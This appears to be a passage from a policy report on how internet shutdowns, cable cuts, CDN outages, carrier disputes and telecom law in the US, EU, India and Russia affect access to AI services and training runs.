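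Closing the national gateway is more useful to a country like China, which has strong AI companies of its own, than to Iran. In a heading, DW describes Iran's approach as the Chinese model "without Chinese infrastructure". An economist quoted in the same coverage estimates that online businesses lost 50% to 90% of their revenue. Closing Iran's gateway would put almost no pressure on foreign AI companies, because they don't officially serve Iran. A country with millions of paying subscribers could do them more damage, but it would also cut its own residents off from the service.

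A state usually cannot stop AI training by shutting down its internet gateway. If all of a run's sites are in one country, its updates never cross the border, and the run can continue through a shutdown as long as the data and software are already there. A run with sites on both sides of the border would lose part of its computing if its traffic went through the gateway. If it used private fiber, the state would probably have to order the fiber's operator separately to cut the link.

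### Satellite links and tunnels

A satellite link can bypass a gateway, and a tunnel, such as a VPN, can hide a forbidden connection inside one that the gateway allows. In June 2025, according to Aceto and colleagues, circumvention tools helped millions of Iranians keep partial access to the global internet. In January 2026, most VPNs stopped working. A tunnel still has to pass through the gateway, so encryption doesn't help when the gateway discards nearly all traffic. More VPNs worked again from 27 January, after the authorities began to reopen connections.

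During the second shutdown, some people shared approved connections with others. In *Internet and Airstrikes*, Madory shows that the little traffic that remained changed as the government cracked down on this sharing.

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, needs no Iranian carrier. Filterwatch reports that terminals inside the country connected "thousands" of people in January. Iran has around 90 million people, so even 90,000 users would have been 0.1% of the population. A messaging app that ran on domestic infrastructure reached hundreds of thousands of people, possibly millions, but it only connected them to others in Iran and couldn't give them access to foreign models.

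Satellite use stayed low because terminals were hard to get and users risked being caught. Capacity was probably not the limit, at least for text, since an assumed 10 Mbit/s satellite connection could carry nearly 60 streamed chatbot answers at once, even at the heaviest overhead in the earlier calculations. Prakash reports that using Starlink carries a prison sentence of up to two years, that the government reportedly jammed satellite signals with mobile military equipment, and that authorities in Tehran searched for dishes on homes. The National also describes door-to-door seizures. Satellite traffic may not appear in measurements of Iran's own networks, so the number of users is uncertain, but nothing published suggests that satellite connections reached nearly as many people as an ordinary mobile operator.

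## Cable breaks, outages and carrier disputes

Most failures take out a single cable, carrier or supplier, whereas Iran's decision to close its gateway removed nearly every route at once. The harm from a single failure depends on whether other routes can carry the traffic. *The Hormuz digital chokepoint* (Maccioni, 2026) cites figures from the International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body, of about 150 to 200 undersea cable faults a year. The number has stayed level since 2014 although the total length of cable has grown. Accidental human activity, mostly fishing and anchoring, causes 70–80% of the faults. A broken cable on its own is therefore weak evidence of an attack, even near a hostile state.

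### The Red Sea, September 2025

More than 90% of the data capacity between Europe and Asia runs through the Red Sea, according to a TeleGeography estimate in Gândul's *Iranul vrea să atace cablurile de internet subacvatice și centrele de date*. Several cables there failed late on 5 September 2025. ThousandEyes, an internet-monitoring company, names four: SEA-ME-WE 4, IMEWE, FALCON and Europe India Gateway.

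The cause was unclear at first. *Red Sea cable cuts disrupt internet in Asia, Middle East* (Gambrell, 2025) reported that the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group that had been attacking ships in the area, denied responsibility. The cable industry's early analysis pointed to a commercial ship dragging its anchor, so the damage was probably accidental, though this has not been proven.

Kentik's *Subsea Cables Parted in Red Sea Again* (2025) traces the failure through routing and traffic data. Shortly after 22:30 UTC, the two main carriers in the United Arab Emirates began losing transit suppliers. Etisalat lost Telecom Italia and later GTT, and du lost Arelion and Tata, whose traffic to du had dropped to zero by 22:40. Etisalat's remaining suppliers took on more of its traffic. In India, the state carrier BSNL lost three suppliers, and by 22:32 one of its routes had switched to another supplier.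 YemenNet, which serves Houthi-controlled Yemen, fell back on a satellite provider. Kentik describes the overall effect on traffic in these countries as subtle, because other large cables on the same route, including SEA-ME-WE 5, AAE-1 and PEACE, were still working.

The large cloud companies stayed connected, but their connections slowed. Kentik, which measures the delay between cloud regions (groups of data centers that serve an area), found that Amazon's connection between Mumbai and Frankfurt stayed slower for days. Google's connection between Tel Aviv and Mumbai and Microsoft's between Dublin and Mumbai also slowed. A cloud company can usually protect traffic between its own regions better than traffic to other clouds, because its engineers control both ends and can choose the backup route. Many of these internal connections slowed anyway because the companies' networks ran over the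 same few cables as everyone else's.

Early press coverage concentrated on Microsoft's Azure, which Kentik thinks may have been one of the least affected clouds. Microsoft, unlike its competitors, had published a notice. In it, as reproduced by PPC Land (2025), Microsoft told customers that it had rerouted the traffic without interruption and that data that used to cross the Middle East would take longer to arrive. Microsoft said the problem began at 05:45 UTC on 6 September, about seven hours after the changes that Kentik observed.

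Reports differ on when Microsoft's service recovered. The Maritime Executive's *Subsea Cable Cuts in Red Sea Increase Data Delays* (2025) reports that Microsoft declared the problem resolved on Sunday, 7 September. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft warns of latency as Red Sea cable cuts disrupt internet* (2025), updated that evening, reports that the company was still warning of delays. Both could be accurate if Microsoft meant only that it had finished rerouting traffic. Cable repairs take much longer. After a drifting cargo ship cut three Red Sea cables in February 2024, repairs took months, according to Gândul.

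The detour would hardly have affected a chatbot serving India from Europe. Assuming it added 10,000 kilometers of fiber, each round trip would have taken about 100 milliseconds longer. In the 3GPP tests described earlier, the first words of an answer arrived after 0.35 seconds on a good connection, and the detour would have raised that to about 0.45 seconds. An agent making 20 round trips in sequence over the same route would have taken about two seconds longer.

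### How the Baltic and Taiwan coped

On 17 November 2024, the BCS East-West Interlink cable between Sweden and Lithuania failed, and the next day so did C-Lion1, between Finland and Germany. Aben's *Does the Internet Route Around Damage?* measured the end-to-end effect of these Baltic cuts using RIPE Atlas, a system of measurement devices that networks host around the world. Its fixed devices, called anchors, test their connections to one another every four minutes. For each pair of anchors, Aben compared the lowest delay shortly before each cut with the lowest delay shortly after.

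Delays rose on about 20% of the paths between Sweden and Lithuania and about 30% of those between Finland and Germany. On the worst-affected tenth of the Swedish–Lithuanian paths, they rose by 10 to 20 milliseconds. Neither cut visibly increased packet loss. The delays also jumped in a single step, as they would if routers had picked a longer path. A gradual climb would have suggested that the backup links were filling up.

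Aben is cautious about generalizing. The Lithuanian side of the comparison had only five anchors, he could not tell which paths had used the broken cables, and the data can't show what a further cut would have done.

On 25 December 2024, five cables between Finland and its neighbors failed or were damaged. Traficom (2024), the Finnish communications regulator, lists the power cable EstLink 2, telecommunications cables belonging to Elisa and CITIC between Helsinki and Tallinn, and Cinia's cable to Germany. In *Communication cables between Estonia and Finland disrupted* (2024), the Estonian Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications reported no noticeable effect on users, citing other undersea cables and land cables through Latvia. The ministry was relaying what the telecom companies had told it, so its report is weaker evidence than Aben's, though it supports the same conclusion.

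Taiwan's main island has several international cables and handled a break in January 2025 by moving traffic to backup routes, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS in *3년간 11번 급소 타격…"목줄 끊을 것" 죽음의 시나리오* (2026). The Matsu islands, which lie close to the Chinese coast and have few cables, were hit harder in February 2023, when two cables broke in succession and residents had poor internet access for weeks. Speeds fell to about 5% of normal. Online banking and card terminals stopped working, and some people gathered near the telecom company's building to use its public Wi-Fi.

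This qualifies the earlier calculation that a text conversation needs very little bandwidth. Five percent of a 100 Mbit/s home line is 5 Mbit/s, enough for about 30 streamed chatbot answers. A card payment needs far less than that, yet the terminals failed. When thousands of people overload a link, packets get lost and connections time out, so nobody gets a proportional share of the remaining bandwidth. A chatbot on Matsu in those weeks would probably have been as unreliable as the banks.

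By 2026, Taiwan had a better backup. When an undersea cable to Dongyin, one of the Matsu islands, broke in late April, the authorities switched on a microwave radio link. Broadband Breakfast's *Taiwan Tests Backup Communications After Cable Break Near China* (2026) reports that mobile, voice and internet services ran normally, though bad weather could cause minor delays, and that only cable television was unavailable.

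Satellites would give Taiwan an alternative to cables, but it would still depend on a supplier. SBS reports that talks between Taiwan's government and Starlink effectively collapsed, partly because of legal restrictions and Elon Musk's remark that Taiwan belongs to China. The government has turned to the European-linked operator OneWeb and is still negotiating with Amazon.

### Accident or sabotage

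Anchors cause most of the disputed breaks. An anchor dragged deliberately leaves much the same marks as one dragged without the crew noticing, so investigators have to prove what the crew knew. The table shows how far they got in each case. The Taiwanese entries draw on SBS, Focus Taiwan's *Chinese barge captain not prosecuted over Dongyin subsea cable damage* (2026) and its Japanese edition.

| Damage | Ship | What authorities established |
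|---|---|---|
| Matsu, February 2023 | A Chinese fishing boat and a Chinese cargo ship | The ships caused the breaks; intent never confirmed |
| Gulf of Finland, December 2024 | Eagle S, a tanker | No charge of deliberate damage; case dismissed, then reopened |
| North of Taiwan, January 2025 | Shunxing 39, a cargo ship | Suspicion only; the ship left the area |
| Taiwan to Penghu, February 2025 | Hong Tai 58, a cargo ship | Court convicted the captain of deliberate damage: three years in prison |
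| Matsu, October 2025 | A Chinese fishing boat | Taiwan deported the captain in January 2026 |
| Gulf of Finland, 31 December 2025 | Fitburg, a cargo ship | Court found that two crew members acted deliberately; captain to appeal |
| Dongyin, March 2026 | Hai Hong Gong 66, a Chinese work barge | No prosecution, for lack of evidence |

Courts have found deliberate damage in two of the seven cases. The Fitburg case is the better documented of these. On the morning of 31 December 2025, Elisa noticed a fault on a cable between Finland and Estonia, and another company, Arelion, soon reported one too. The Finnish Border Guard called the ship, whose crew denied any problem. It then saw from a helicopter that an anchor appeared to be down (The Maritime Executive's *Captain and Boatswain Go on Trial in Finland for Anchor Dragging Incident*). At trial, the captain and the boatswain said they had believed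 the anchor was secure and that ice on the deck had made the controls hard to reach. Prosecutors answered that investigators had found no mechanical fault.

The Helsinki District Court ruled in November 2026 that the captain and boatswain had acted intentionally when the ship dragged its anchor chain along the seabed for about 130 kilometers. gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member* (2026) reports that the court sentenced the captain to three years and six months and the boatswain to two years and ten months, and ordered them to jointly pay about €1.9 million in damages.

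The verdict concerns the two men, and neither gCaptain nor Meduza's *Finnish court sentences Russian captain to 3.5 years* (2026) mentions a finding that a government gave them orders. Officials in the region have blamed Russia for the Baltic incidents as a group, and Western officials claim that the Russian military tried out new equipment for disabling cables in the Atlantic in 2026. No court has tested these accusations and intelligence claims.

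The Helsinki District Court dismissed the Eagle S case in October 2025 without deciding what happened, because it could not apply Finnish criminal law to the events. It reasoned that under the law of the sea, only the ship's flag state or the crew's home countries could prosecute. Finnish prosecutors had argued that the crew knew about the anchor's poor condition, but according to the *District Court judgment in the criminal case involving the tanker EAGLE S* (2025), they did not allege intentional damage. The Court of Appeal has since reopened the case. It argued that the incident stopped being a maritime accident once the crew denied to the authorities that the anchor was dragging, and that the consequences fell on Finland.

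The case of the Dongyin barge shows the opposite risk, that of mistaking carelessness or bad luck for sabotage. CNA's *台馬3號海纜損壞案 工作船長罪嫌不足連江地檢不起訴* (2026) reports that the captain had contacted staff at Chunghwa Telecom, Taiwan's largest carrier, before starting work. Prosecutors concluded that they could not show negligence, let alone intent.

For an AI company planning its connections, the cause of a break matters less than the likelihood of a second. Accidents seldom break two independent routes in the same week, but an attacker can cut both, or wait until one is under repair and cut the other.

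### Iran's threats to cables in the Strait of Hormuz

Iran has threatened that kind of attack in the Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman. During the war that began in February 2026, strikes hit Amazon Web Services data centers in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Undersea cables were still undamaged in late April, when Maccioni wrote. The fighting largely stopped after the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June. But in October, Iran's threats became more specific as American officials spoke of new strikes.

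Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened to destroy data centers and AI facilities. Revolutionary Guards spokesman Hossein Mohebbi then called seven major internet cables under the strait new targets (ynet). Two Iranian security officials told Reuters anonymously that Tehran had detailed plans to attack cables if the United States and Israel struck again, and one said Iran might try to block repairs. Outlook India's *The Internet Beneath The Strait* notes that no published Iranian plan backs up their account.

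Windward, an Israeli maritime-intelligence company, reported that at least four ships linked to Iran slowed, circled or switched off their tracking signals above cables in the Gulf of Oman. One tanker circled the unfinished 2Africa cable for just over four hours on 14 October, and a fishing boat stayed above two other cables from 21 to 26 October. Windward considers the pattern consistent with mapping the cables or laying explosives, but the evidence is circumstantial. Sidharth Kaushal, a naval specialist at the British research institute RUSI, told the Financial Times that it might be coincidence, or a demonstration of what Iran could do in a war. So far there have been threats and suspicious movements, but no confirmed attack on a cable. According to *REPORTED*, on the blog seemorerocks, a fault on SEA-ME-WE 5 off Pakistan in November slowed some connections until operators rerouted the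 traffic, with no reported sign of sabotage.

An attack would hurt some countries much more than others. Less than 1% of the world's international bandwidth passes through the strait, according to TeleGeography's Alan Mauldin, so users elsewhere would barely notice. But LB.ua, citing TeleGeography, reports that Iraq, Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar depend entirely on cables under the strait for internet access. TeleGeography counts six working cables there, one fewer than the Revolutionary Guards count, and three more under construction. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are less exposed because they also have coastline outside the strait.

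For people in the four dependent countries, losing the cables would have much the same effect as closing the national gateway. They would lose access to models hosted abroad, but local models and single-campus training runs could continue. AI data centers there that serve foreign customers would lose more, because their inference traffic would stop or shrink to what satellites and any land links could carry, leaving their chips mostly idle. A foreign developer training a model there might also lose its remote connection to the run. It would then need to have staff on site or to have decided beforehand whether the run should continue unsupervised.

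Unlike destroying a data center, cutting the cables leaves the chips in place and can be undone, unless the attacker also keeps repair ships away. Gândul reports that these ships can't work in war zones and that an outage could last weeks or months.

Iran's threats alone have halted work on several cable projects, according to Masha Kotkin, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and a former State Department official. The Gulf states need those cables for the AI and cloud industries that they hope will replace oil income, so the delays hurt them. The countries that most need a second route also have to wait longer for one.

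### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

After a cable cut, the rest of the network can route traffic around the break. But when Cloudflare failed on 18 November 2025, the routes stayed up, so traffic kept going to machines that could not respond. That outage, mentioned earlier, affected ChatGPT and reportedly Claude.

A routine change to database permissions triggered the outage. Engineers made it at 11:05 UTC, if the timeline in dbaplus Community's *Why Did Cloudflare’s Global Outage Happen on Nov 18 2025?* uses Chinese time. The change caused a database to list the same entries more than once. Cloudflare uses that list to build a file that helps its software tell bots from human visitors. The duplicates doubled the file's size, taking it past the software's limit of 200 entries, and the software crashed. Cloudflare dates the first significant failures to 11:20 UTC.

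Outside measurements also point to a server fault. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) found that users received HTTP 500 responses, the standard code for an internal server error. If the network had been at fault, requests would have gone unanswered. A first workaround at about 13:05 UTC reduced the damage without removing the cause. The main recovery came by 14:30 and the last services returned at 17:06, according to Stas in Ops' *Cloudflare Incident* (2025). Some users were affected for nearly six hours, almost twice as long as the main disruption.

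None of these explanations involves the data centers where the models run, so the chips there could presumably have served the requests that Cloudflare was rejecting throughout the outage.

Users could not have avoided the outage by switching to a second internet provider or a VPN, because either would have taken them to another Cloudflare location running the same software with the same faulty file. The AI company could have pointed its web address at its own servers or at another content-delivery network, but only if it had arranged this in advance with enough capacity, and it would have lost the protection against attacks that it pays Cloudflare for. Business customers who reached the same model through a cloud provider that did not use Cloudflare could presumably have kept working.

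The same position would let Cloudflare refuse one customer on purpose, whereas a cable owner would have to disconnect everyone sharing the fiber.

### Carriers that withdraw service or withhold capacity

Three disputes show what happens when a carrier acts deliberately. None involved an AI service, but each concerned a type of connection that AI services also use.

The first followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Cogent, an American carrier that sold transit to large Russian networks, began disconnecting them on 4 March. Its chief executive, Dave Schaeffer, said he wanted to deny the Russian government a tool for cyberattacks, not to cut off ordinary Russians. Lumen, whose private networks for AI companies were discussed earlier, announced its own withdrawal a few days later, citing security risks. Both were among the main foreign suppliers of transit to Russia, but Russian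 networks stayed connected to the rest of the world because other international carriers, including Arelion, continued to serve them. Isolating the country would have required nearly all its foreign suppliers to leave together, and those that stayed had a commercial reason to do so.

Rerouting worked much less well in the United States in 2013 and 2014, when carriers and access providers let the ports between their networks fill up. Netflix sent much of its video through transit carriers such as Cogent, which handed it over to Comcast, Verizon and other access providers. The companies disagreed about who should pay for bigger connections, so nobody upgraded the ports, and they could not carry all the traffic during evening viewing hours.

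According to Netflix's monthly figures, its average speed for Comcast subscribers fell by about a quarter between October 2013 and January 2014, to 1.51 Mbit/s. In February, Netflix agreed to pay Comcast for direct connections, and in March the average reached 2.50 Mbit/s. Comcast maintained that Netflix had caused the slowdown by choosing crowded routes. Cogent also shares some responsibility, since it later acknowledged that it had put some customers' traffic ahead of wholesale traffic like Netflix's when ports were full.

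Measurement Lab, a research platform that collects speed tests from volunteers, provided independent evidence. Its researchers found that performance over a single transit carrier collapsed for customers of some access providers but stayed normal for customers of others in the same city. A capacity shortage in the carrier's own network would have affected both groups, so the researchers concluded that the slowdowns were tied to business relationships between particular companies. Speed tests can't show which side had refused to pay.

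Netflix could change transit carriers, but every path to a Comcast subscriber still ended in Comcast's network. An AI company would be in the same position. By the earlier calculations, its text conversations would be affected less than its live video, file uploads or agents.

Deutsche Telekom and Meta went to court over payment for direct connections between their networks. Meta had paid the German carrier for these connections, and when the contract ended, it kept using them while the two sides argued over a new price. In May 2024 the Cologne Regional Court ordered Meta to pay about €20 million. That September, Meta gave up the direct connections and sent its traffic for Deutsche Telekom's customers through a third-party transit network. People could still open Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The new route also led into Deutsche Telekom's network, so the carrier would still have had power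 over the last stretch if the transit connections had filled up.

### Where rerouting worked and where it failed

Rerouting worked after the Red Sea, Baltic and January 2025 Taiwan cable cuts, the loss of two carriers in Russia, and Meta's break with Deutsche Telekom because independent links with spare capacity already existed. It failed on Matsu in 2023 because too little capacity remained. It could not get around Cloudflare or Comcast because, in each case, every available path ended at that company. A second cable can provide the missing capacity, as Dongyin's microwave link did on a small scale. To avoid depending on one company, the service has to arrange a second intermediary in advance, or the user has to hold a contract with a second access provider.

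None of these cases was an attempt to stop an AI training run, and the reassuring ones are weak evidence of how such an attempt would go. The cloud providers' backup routes carried ordinary traffic, which engineers could spread over several surviving cables. The traffic between two training sites can be too large to reroute over a company's ordinary network, so an operator without a second route would have to switch to a training method that sends less data.

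## What states can order and carriers can refuse

Cogent chose to leave Russia, and Netflix and Comcast settled their dispute by contract. The law determines how freely carriers can make such decisions and whether a government could force them to act. A state may have the power to order a carrier to disconnect someone, to license carriers and exclude some, or to require them to serve everyone who asks.

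### Licensing and excluding carriers in the United States

A common carrier is a company that offers to carry anyone's communications for a fee. Under section 214 of the Communications Act of 1934, it needs a certificate from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before it builds, acquires or operates an interstate line. In 1999 the FCC granted this permission in advance to every domestic carrier, which is called blanket authority. It excluded international service because of security concerns, according to National Law Review's *FCC Proposes More Frequent Scrutiny of International Section 214 Authorization Holders*, so a carrier still has to apply to connect the United States with another country.

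The FCC can refuse or revoke these permissions. In 2019 it denied China Mobile's American subsidiary an international authorization. In 2021 it revoked China Telecom (Americas)'s domestic and international authority and gave the company 60 days to end the services involved, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Terminates China Telecom Services in the US*. China Unicom's American subsidiary and two smaller companies, Pacific Networks and ComNet, lost theirs in 2022. Federal appeals courts upheld all the revocations. One of the grounds was that China Telecom's network had misrouted large amounts of traffic, often for months and sometimes including US government traffic, according to the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats in Domestic Telecommunications Service* (2026).

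The power to revoke a carrier's license is well tested, but it covers only part of a carrier's business. The FCC acknowledges that its current interpretation of section 214(a) does not cover services based on the Internet Protocol. A Chinese carrier could therefore lose its telephone business and still run data centers and points of presence in the United States. The revocations also did not affect the blanket authority of the carriers' affiliates. In an FCC statement, chairman Brendan Carr calls such continued operation an "End Run" around the agency's rules.

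Those rules center on the Covered List, a register of communications equipment and services that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. The FCC publishes the list but can add entries only after a determination by a security agency, an interagency body, the Commerce Department or Congress. Since December 2025 the list has also covered whole categories of foreign-made products, including drones and consumer routers, according to Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). Companies located in the United States can also be listed. In July 2026 the FCC added a California company, citing its links to Chinese carriers and its Chinese owner, according to The Straits Times' *US plans to ban Chinese telecom firms from direct access*.

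### The proposal to cut off listed Chinese carriers

On 30 April 2026 the FCC adopted a notice, FCC 26-29, which invites comments and does not itself change any rule. *China Unicom and US telecom group file objections* (Qi, 2026) calls it a proposed ban on interconnection, but the FCC's formal proposal is narrower, and the notice only asks for views on a ban.

| Measure | What the FCC does in the notice |
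|---|---|
| End blanket domestic authority for companies named on the Covered List and their affiliates | Proposes it |
| Let an excluded company apply individually, with a review by security agencies | Proposes it |
| Withdraw authority that listed companies already hold | Asks how: case by case, or automatically, for example after six months |
| Forbid US carriers to interconnect with excluded companies | Asks whether to; tentatively concludes that it has the power |
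| Forbid interconnection with listed companies' data centers and points of presence | Asks whether to |
| Extend the exclusion to any company controlled by a "foreign adversary" | Asks whether to |
| Forbid other license holders to deal with carriers refused or stripped of international authority on security grounds | Asks whether to, and whether it has the power |

The data-center measure would require American carriers to stop connecting to the Chinese-owned buildings. The owners could keep operating them, but a data center that no US carrier will connect to is of little use for serving American customers, so an AI service hosted there would have to move.

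The FCC also asks whether to exempt particular points of presence, so that listed companies keep a limited ability to interconnect, or to let its Wireline Competition Bureau grant waivers for individual sites. If the FCC exempted only a few sites, the remaining direct traffic would pass through places that it had chosen and could later close.

#### The legal argument

The FCC bases its claim to authority over interconnection mainly on section 201(b), which outlaws unreasonable practices by carriers in interstate and foreign communications. It tentatively concludes that connecting with a company excluded for security reasons would be such a practice. Section 251(a) obliges telecommunications carriers to interconnect with one another, but the FCC would read its phrase "other telecommunications carriers" to exclude companies without authority to operate, so carriers would have no duty to connect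 with them.

For comparison, the FCC points to its database of voice providers, which it uses against illegal robocalls. When it removes a provider for breaking the rules, other companies must stop accepting that provider's calls. The FCC uses this power regularly. After eight providers ignored requests to trace calls, it gave every operator on US networks two days from 13 November 2026 to stop accepting their traffic, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026). The FCC has also cited national security as a ground for removal in three orders concerning companies tied to Chinese carriers. A legal note on Mondaq reports that correcting these companies' paperwork might not be enough to keep them in the database.

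The comparison works well for telephone calls but less well for internet traffic, which has no such database. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes Limits on Section 214 Authority for Covered List* (2026) raises the question of whether the ban would cover peering. If peering isn't a common-carrier service, section 201(b) is a doubtful basis for banning it. The FCC tried another route in 2024, when it classified broadband as a telecommunications service and ordered the Chinese carriers to stop providing it, but an appeals court struck down that classification in January 2025. A rule covering internet peering would therefore almost certainly be challenged in court.

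#### Objections and status

China Unicom's American subsidiary told the FCC that Chinese-funded operators are the main gateways for traffic between the two countries, and that a blanket ban would "fundamentally fracture" part of the global network. A large American telecom trade group also objected. Qi's account of the filing appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, but relies on Reuters. NTCA (2026), which represents rural carriers, supports the security aim but asked the FCC not to accidentally undermine connectivity while telephone networks move to internet technology.

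China Unicom has an interest in making the damage sound large. If the FCC banned only direct connections, traffic could still pass through a carrier in Japan or Singapore, with longer delays. Banning indirect connections too would be much harder to enforce, because US carriers would have to trace where their foreign partners' traffic came from. Either way, American AI companies would lose few users, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't officially serve China. The effect would be greater for Americans who use models hosted in China.

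The comment period ended on 7 July (Govly, *FCC Proposed Rule to Exclude National Security Threat Entities*, 2026). The FCC has not adopted the interconnection or data-center measures. On 19 November it voted separately to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to US phone numbers (Mack, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*, 2026). Tiền Phong's *Mâu thuẫn Mỹ*, which reports China's 22 November protest against that vote, describes the connection and data-center bans as still under consideration.

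### International carriers and undersea cables

The FCC adopted its October 2026 draft order on international carriers on 29 October (National Law Review, *FCC Download*, 2026). According to the law firm Wiley's *Unpacking The FCC’s International Section 214 Overhaul* (2026), carriers with international authority may not add Covered List equipment but don't have to remove what they already have. They must meet basic cybersecurity standards within a year of the order taking effect and report material changes to their ownership, facilities or services within 30 days.

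They must also tell the FCC where their traffic crosses the land borders with Canada and Mexico, including data centers, points of presence and private interconnection points with routers at the crossing. These reports would show the FCC much of the route an inference request takes between Toronto and a model in Virginia. A cloud company that carries only its own traffic may not need section 214 authority, so its private crossings may be missing from the reports.

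In the same decision, the FCC invited comments on going further. According to a Steptoe analysis on Mondaq (2026), the draft version would restrict new fiber and capacity deals that give listed companies control over infrastructure, and contracts would pass the restriction on to customers further down the chain. If the FCC adopts this, the restriction could appear in an AI company's own contract for leased capacity.

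Undersea cables need a separate license under the Cable Landing License Act of 1921, which the government can withhold or revoke to promote US security. Under stricter rules adopted in August 2025, the FCC (2025) presumes that companies on the Covered List, or under a foreign adversary's control, don't qualify. An applicant can overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that it doesn't apply to them, that the license would pose no security risk, or that the security benefits would substantially outweigh any risk. In 2026 the FCC added a fast track for operators that security agencies have already vetted and began requiring a license for companies that deploy the terminal equipment at the ends of a cable, according to Telecompaper's *FCC approves fast-track process for vetted subsea cable operators*.

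American-owned cables still need a license. Google and Facebook helped finance the Pacific Light Cable Network, which was meant to connect Los Angeles with Hong Kong. In 2020 US security agencies recommended that the FCC refuse the Hong Kong connection. The companies changed their plans and received a license covering only links to Taiwan and the Philippines.

### The president's emergency power

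None of these powers lets the FCC simply switch off a working network for a day. The closest provision in American law is section 706 of the Communications Act, which gives the president different powers over radio and over wires.

The president can close radio stations or place them under government control after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency. These plausibly include mobile towers and satellite ground stations. His power over wires applies only if he proclaims "a state or threat of war involving the United States" and considers the action necessary for national security and defense. He can then close "any facility or station for wire communication", or have a government department use or control it. This power lasts until six months after the war or threat ends, unless Congress sets an earlier date.

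Congress added the wire provision in January 1942, when wires carried telephone calls and telegrams, and lawyers disagree about whether it extends to the internet. The Act defines wire communication as transmission by "wire, cable, or other like connection", along with the facilities and services incidental to it. That definition fits a fiber-optic cable fairly well, and perhaps the routers at each end. In 2010 three senators promoting a cybersecurity bill that critics called an internet "kill switch" replied that section 706 already gave the president broader power than their bill would.

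The argument for a narrower reading is that Congress could not have meant to give the president control of a network that didn't yet exist and on which most of the economy now depends. Courts have become reluctant to find such broad powers in old statutes, although it's unclear how far this applies to powers given directly to the president. An order aimed at particular services because of what they publish would also face a First Amendment challenge. No president is known to have used section 706 to close part of the internet, and no court has decided whether one could.

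The Department of Homeland Security and mobile carriers have a protocol, Standard Operating Procedure 303, for shutting down wireless service in an area during an emergency, for instance to stop someone from detonating a bomb by phone. It sets out how officials would make and verify a request, but it doesn't settle what the law allows them to order. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the department could withhold the text from the public.

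### When a carrier has to serve

Section 201(a) requires a common carrier to provide service on reasonable request, and section 202 forbids unreasonable discrimination between customers. Under section 214, a carrier also needs the FCC's permission before it discontinues service to a community. Section 251 requires telecommunications carriers to connect with each other directly or indirectly, and puts heavier duties on the old local telephone companies. The FCC has proposed ending the main interconnection duties that apply only to those companies by 31 December 2028, according to PolicyRisk's *FCC Trims Old Rules for Smoother Internet Calls*.

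These duties apply only to common-carrier services. In 2024 the FCC adopted net neutrality rules, which barred broadband providers from blocking or throttling lawful traffic or favoring some of it for payment. The FCC could do this only by treating broadband as a telecommunications service. On 2 January 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that broadband is an "information service," which the FCC can't subject to such rules. The court no longer had to defer to the agency's interpretation of the law, because the Supreme Court had ended such deference six months earlier.

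The ruling removed the federal rule but left state laws in place. California prohibits broadband providers from blocking lawful services or slowing them because of their content, and in 2022 a federal appeals court allowed the state to enforce that law. A provider could try to treat Californians differently, but a national provider might find it simpler to follow California's rule everywhere.

Private fiber contracts also usually fall outside common-carrier duties because the seller chooses its customers and negotiates terms with each one. Courts ask whether a company does this or offers the service to all comers on similar terms. In 1994 the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals applied this test to dark fiber. The FCC had treated four regional telephone companies as common carriers when they leased dark fiber, because they had filed their individual contracts with the agency. The court held that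 filing the contracts was not enough to show that the companies had offered dark fiber to the public.

A billion-dollar fiber deal with a cloud company looks much more like private carriage than a telephone line does. The carrier can refuse the deal, and once it signs, the contract sets its obligations. A standard leased circuit that a carrier offers to any business on published terms is more likely to count as common carriage, so a small business leasing one may have a stronger legal right to service than the cloud company does.

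### Europe, India and Russia

The European Union still has a net neutrality rule, but the United States no longer does. Regulation 2015/2120 requires internet access providers to treat all traffic equally, whatever the sender, receiver, content or application. Providers can manage traffic for technical reasons, but they can block or slow particular services only to obey the law, protect the network or deal with exceptional or temporary congestion. An access provider that slowed ChatGPT to favor a partner's chatbot would break the rule. The regulation covers internet access offered to the public, so it doesn't protect a private link between two training sites.

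The exception for obeying the law gives governments broad scope to order carriers to block traffic. In March 2022, for example, EU sanctions required access providers to block the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. For AI services, regulators have tended to direct their orders to the developer instead. In March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority issued an order on ChatGPT to OpenAI, which then blocked Italian users itself.

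In India, section 20 of the Telecommunications Act 2023 allows the central government or a state government to suspend telecommunication services in a public emergency or in the interest of public safety. The order can apply to a class of services or to particular people. Under rules issued in 2024, a senior home-affairs official must give the order in writing, with reasons, and it can last no more than 15 days. If there is no time to wait for that official, a more junior one can give the order, but it lapses unless the senior official confirms it within 24 hours. A review committee then examines whether the order was lawful.

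These limits came largely from a 2020 Supreme Court judgment on the Jammu and Kashmir shutdown, in which the court held that the government could not suspend the internet indefinitely and had to publish its orders. High-speed mobile internet did not return to the whole territory until February 2021, 18 months after the shutdown began. Indian courts can review an order, but usually only after users have lost service.

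Russia's law depends less on the carrier's cooperation. A 2019 amendment to its communications law, often called the sovereign internet law, requires operators to install filtering equipment supplied by the state. Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, can use this equipment to control traffic directly and can take over central management of the network when it declares a threat. Because the regulator runs the filter, a Russian carrier may have no order to refuse, whereas an Indian carrier has to carry out orders itself and could in principle refuse one and go to court.

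In March 2021 Roskomnadzor used this system to slow Twitter. The filter apparently searched for "t.co", Twitter's address for shortened links, and also slowed unrelated sites whose names contained those characters, including Microsoft's. A filter aimed at one AI service could also affect unrelated sites.

### Could an American carrier cut off an AI company?

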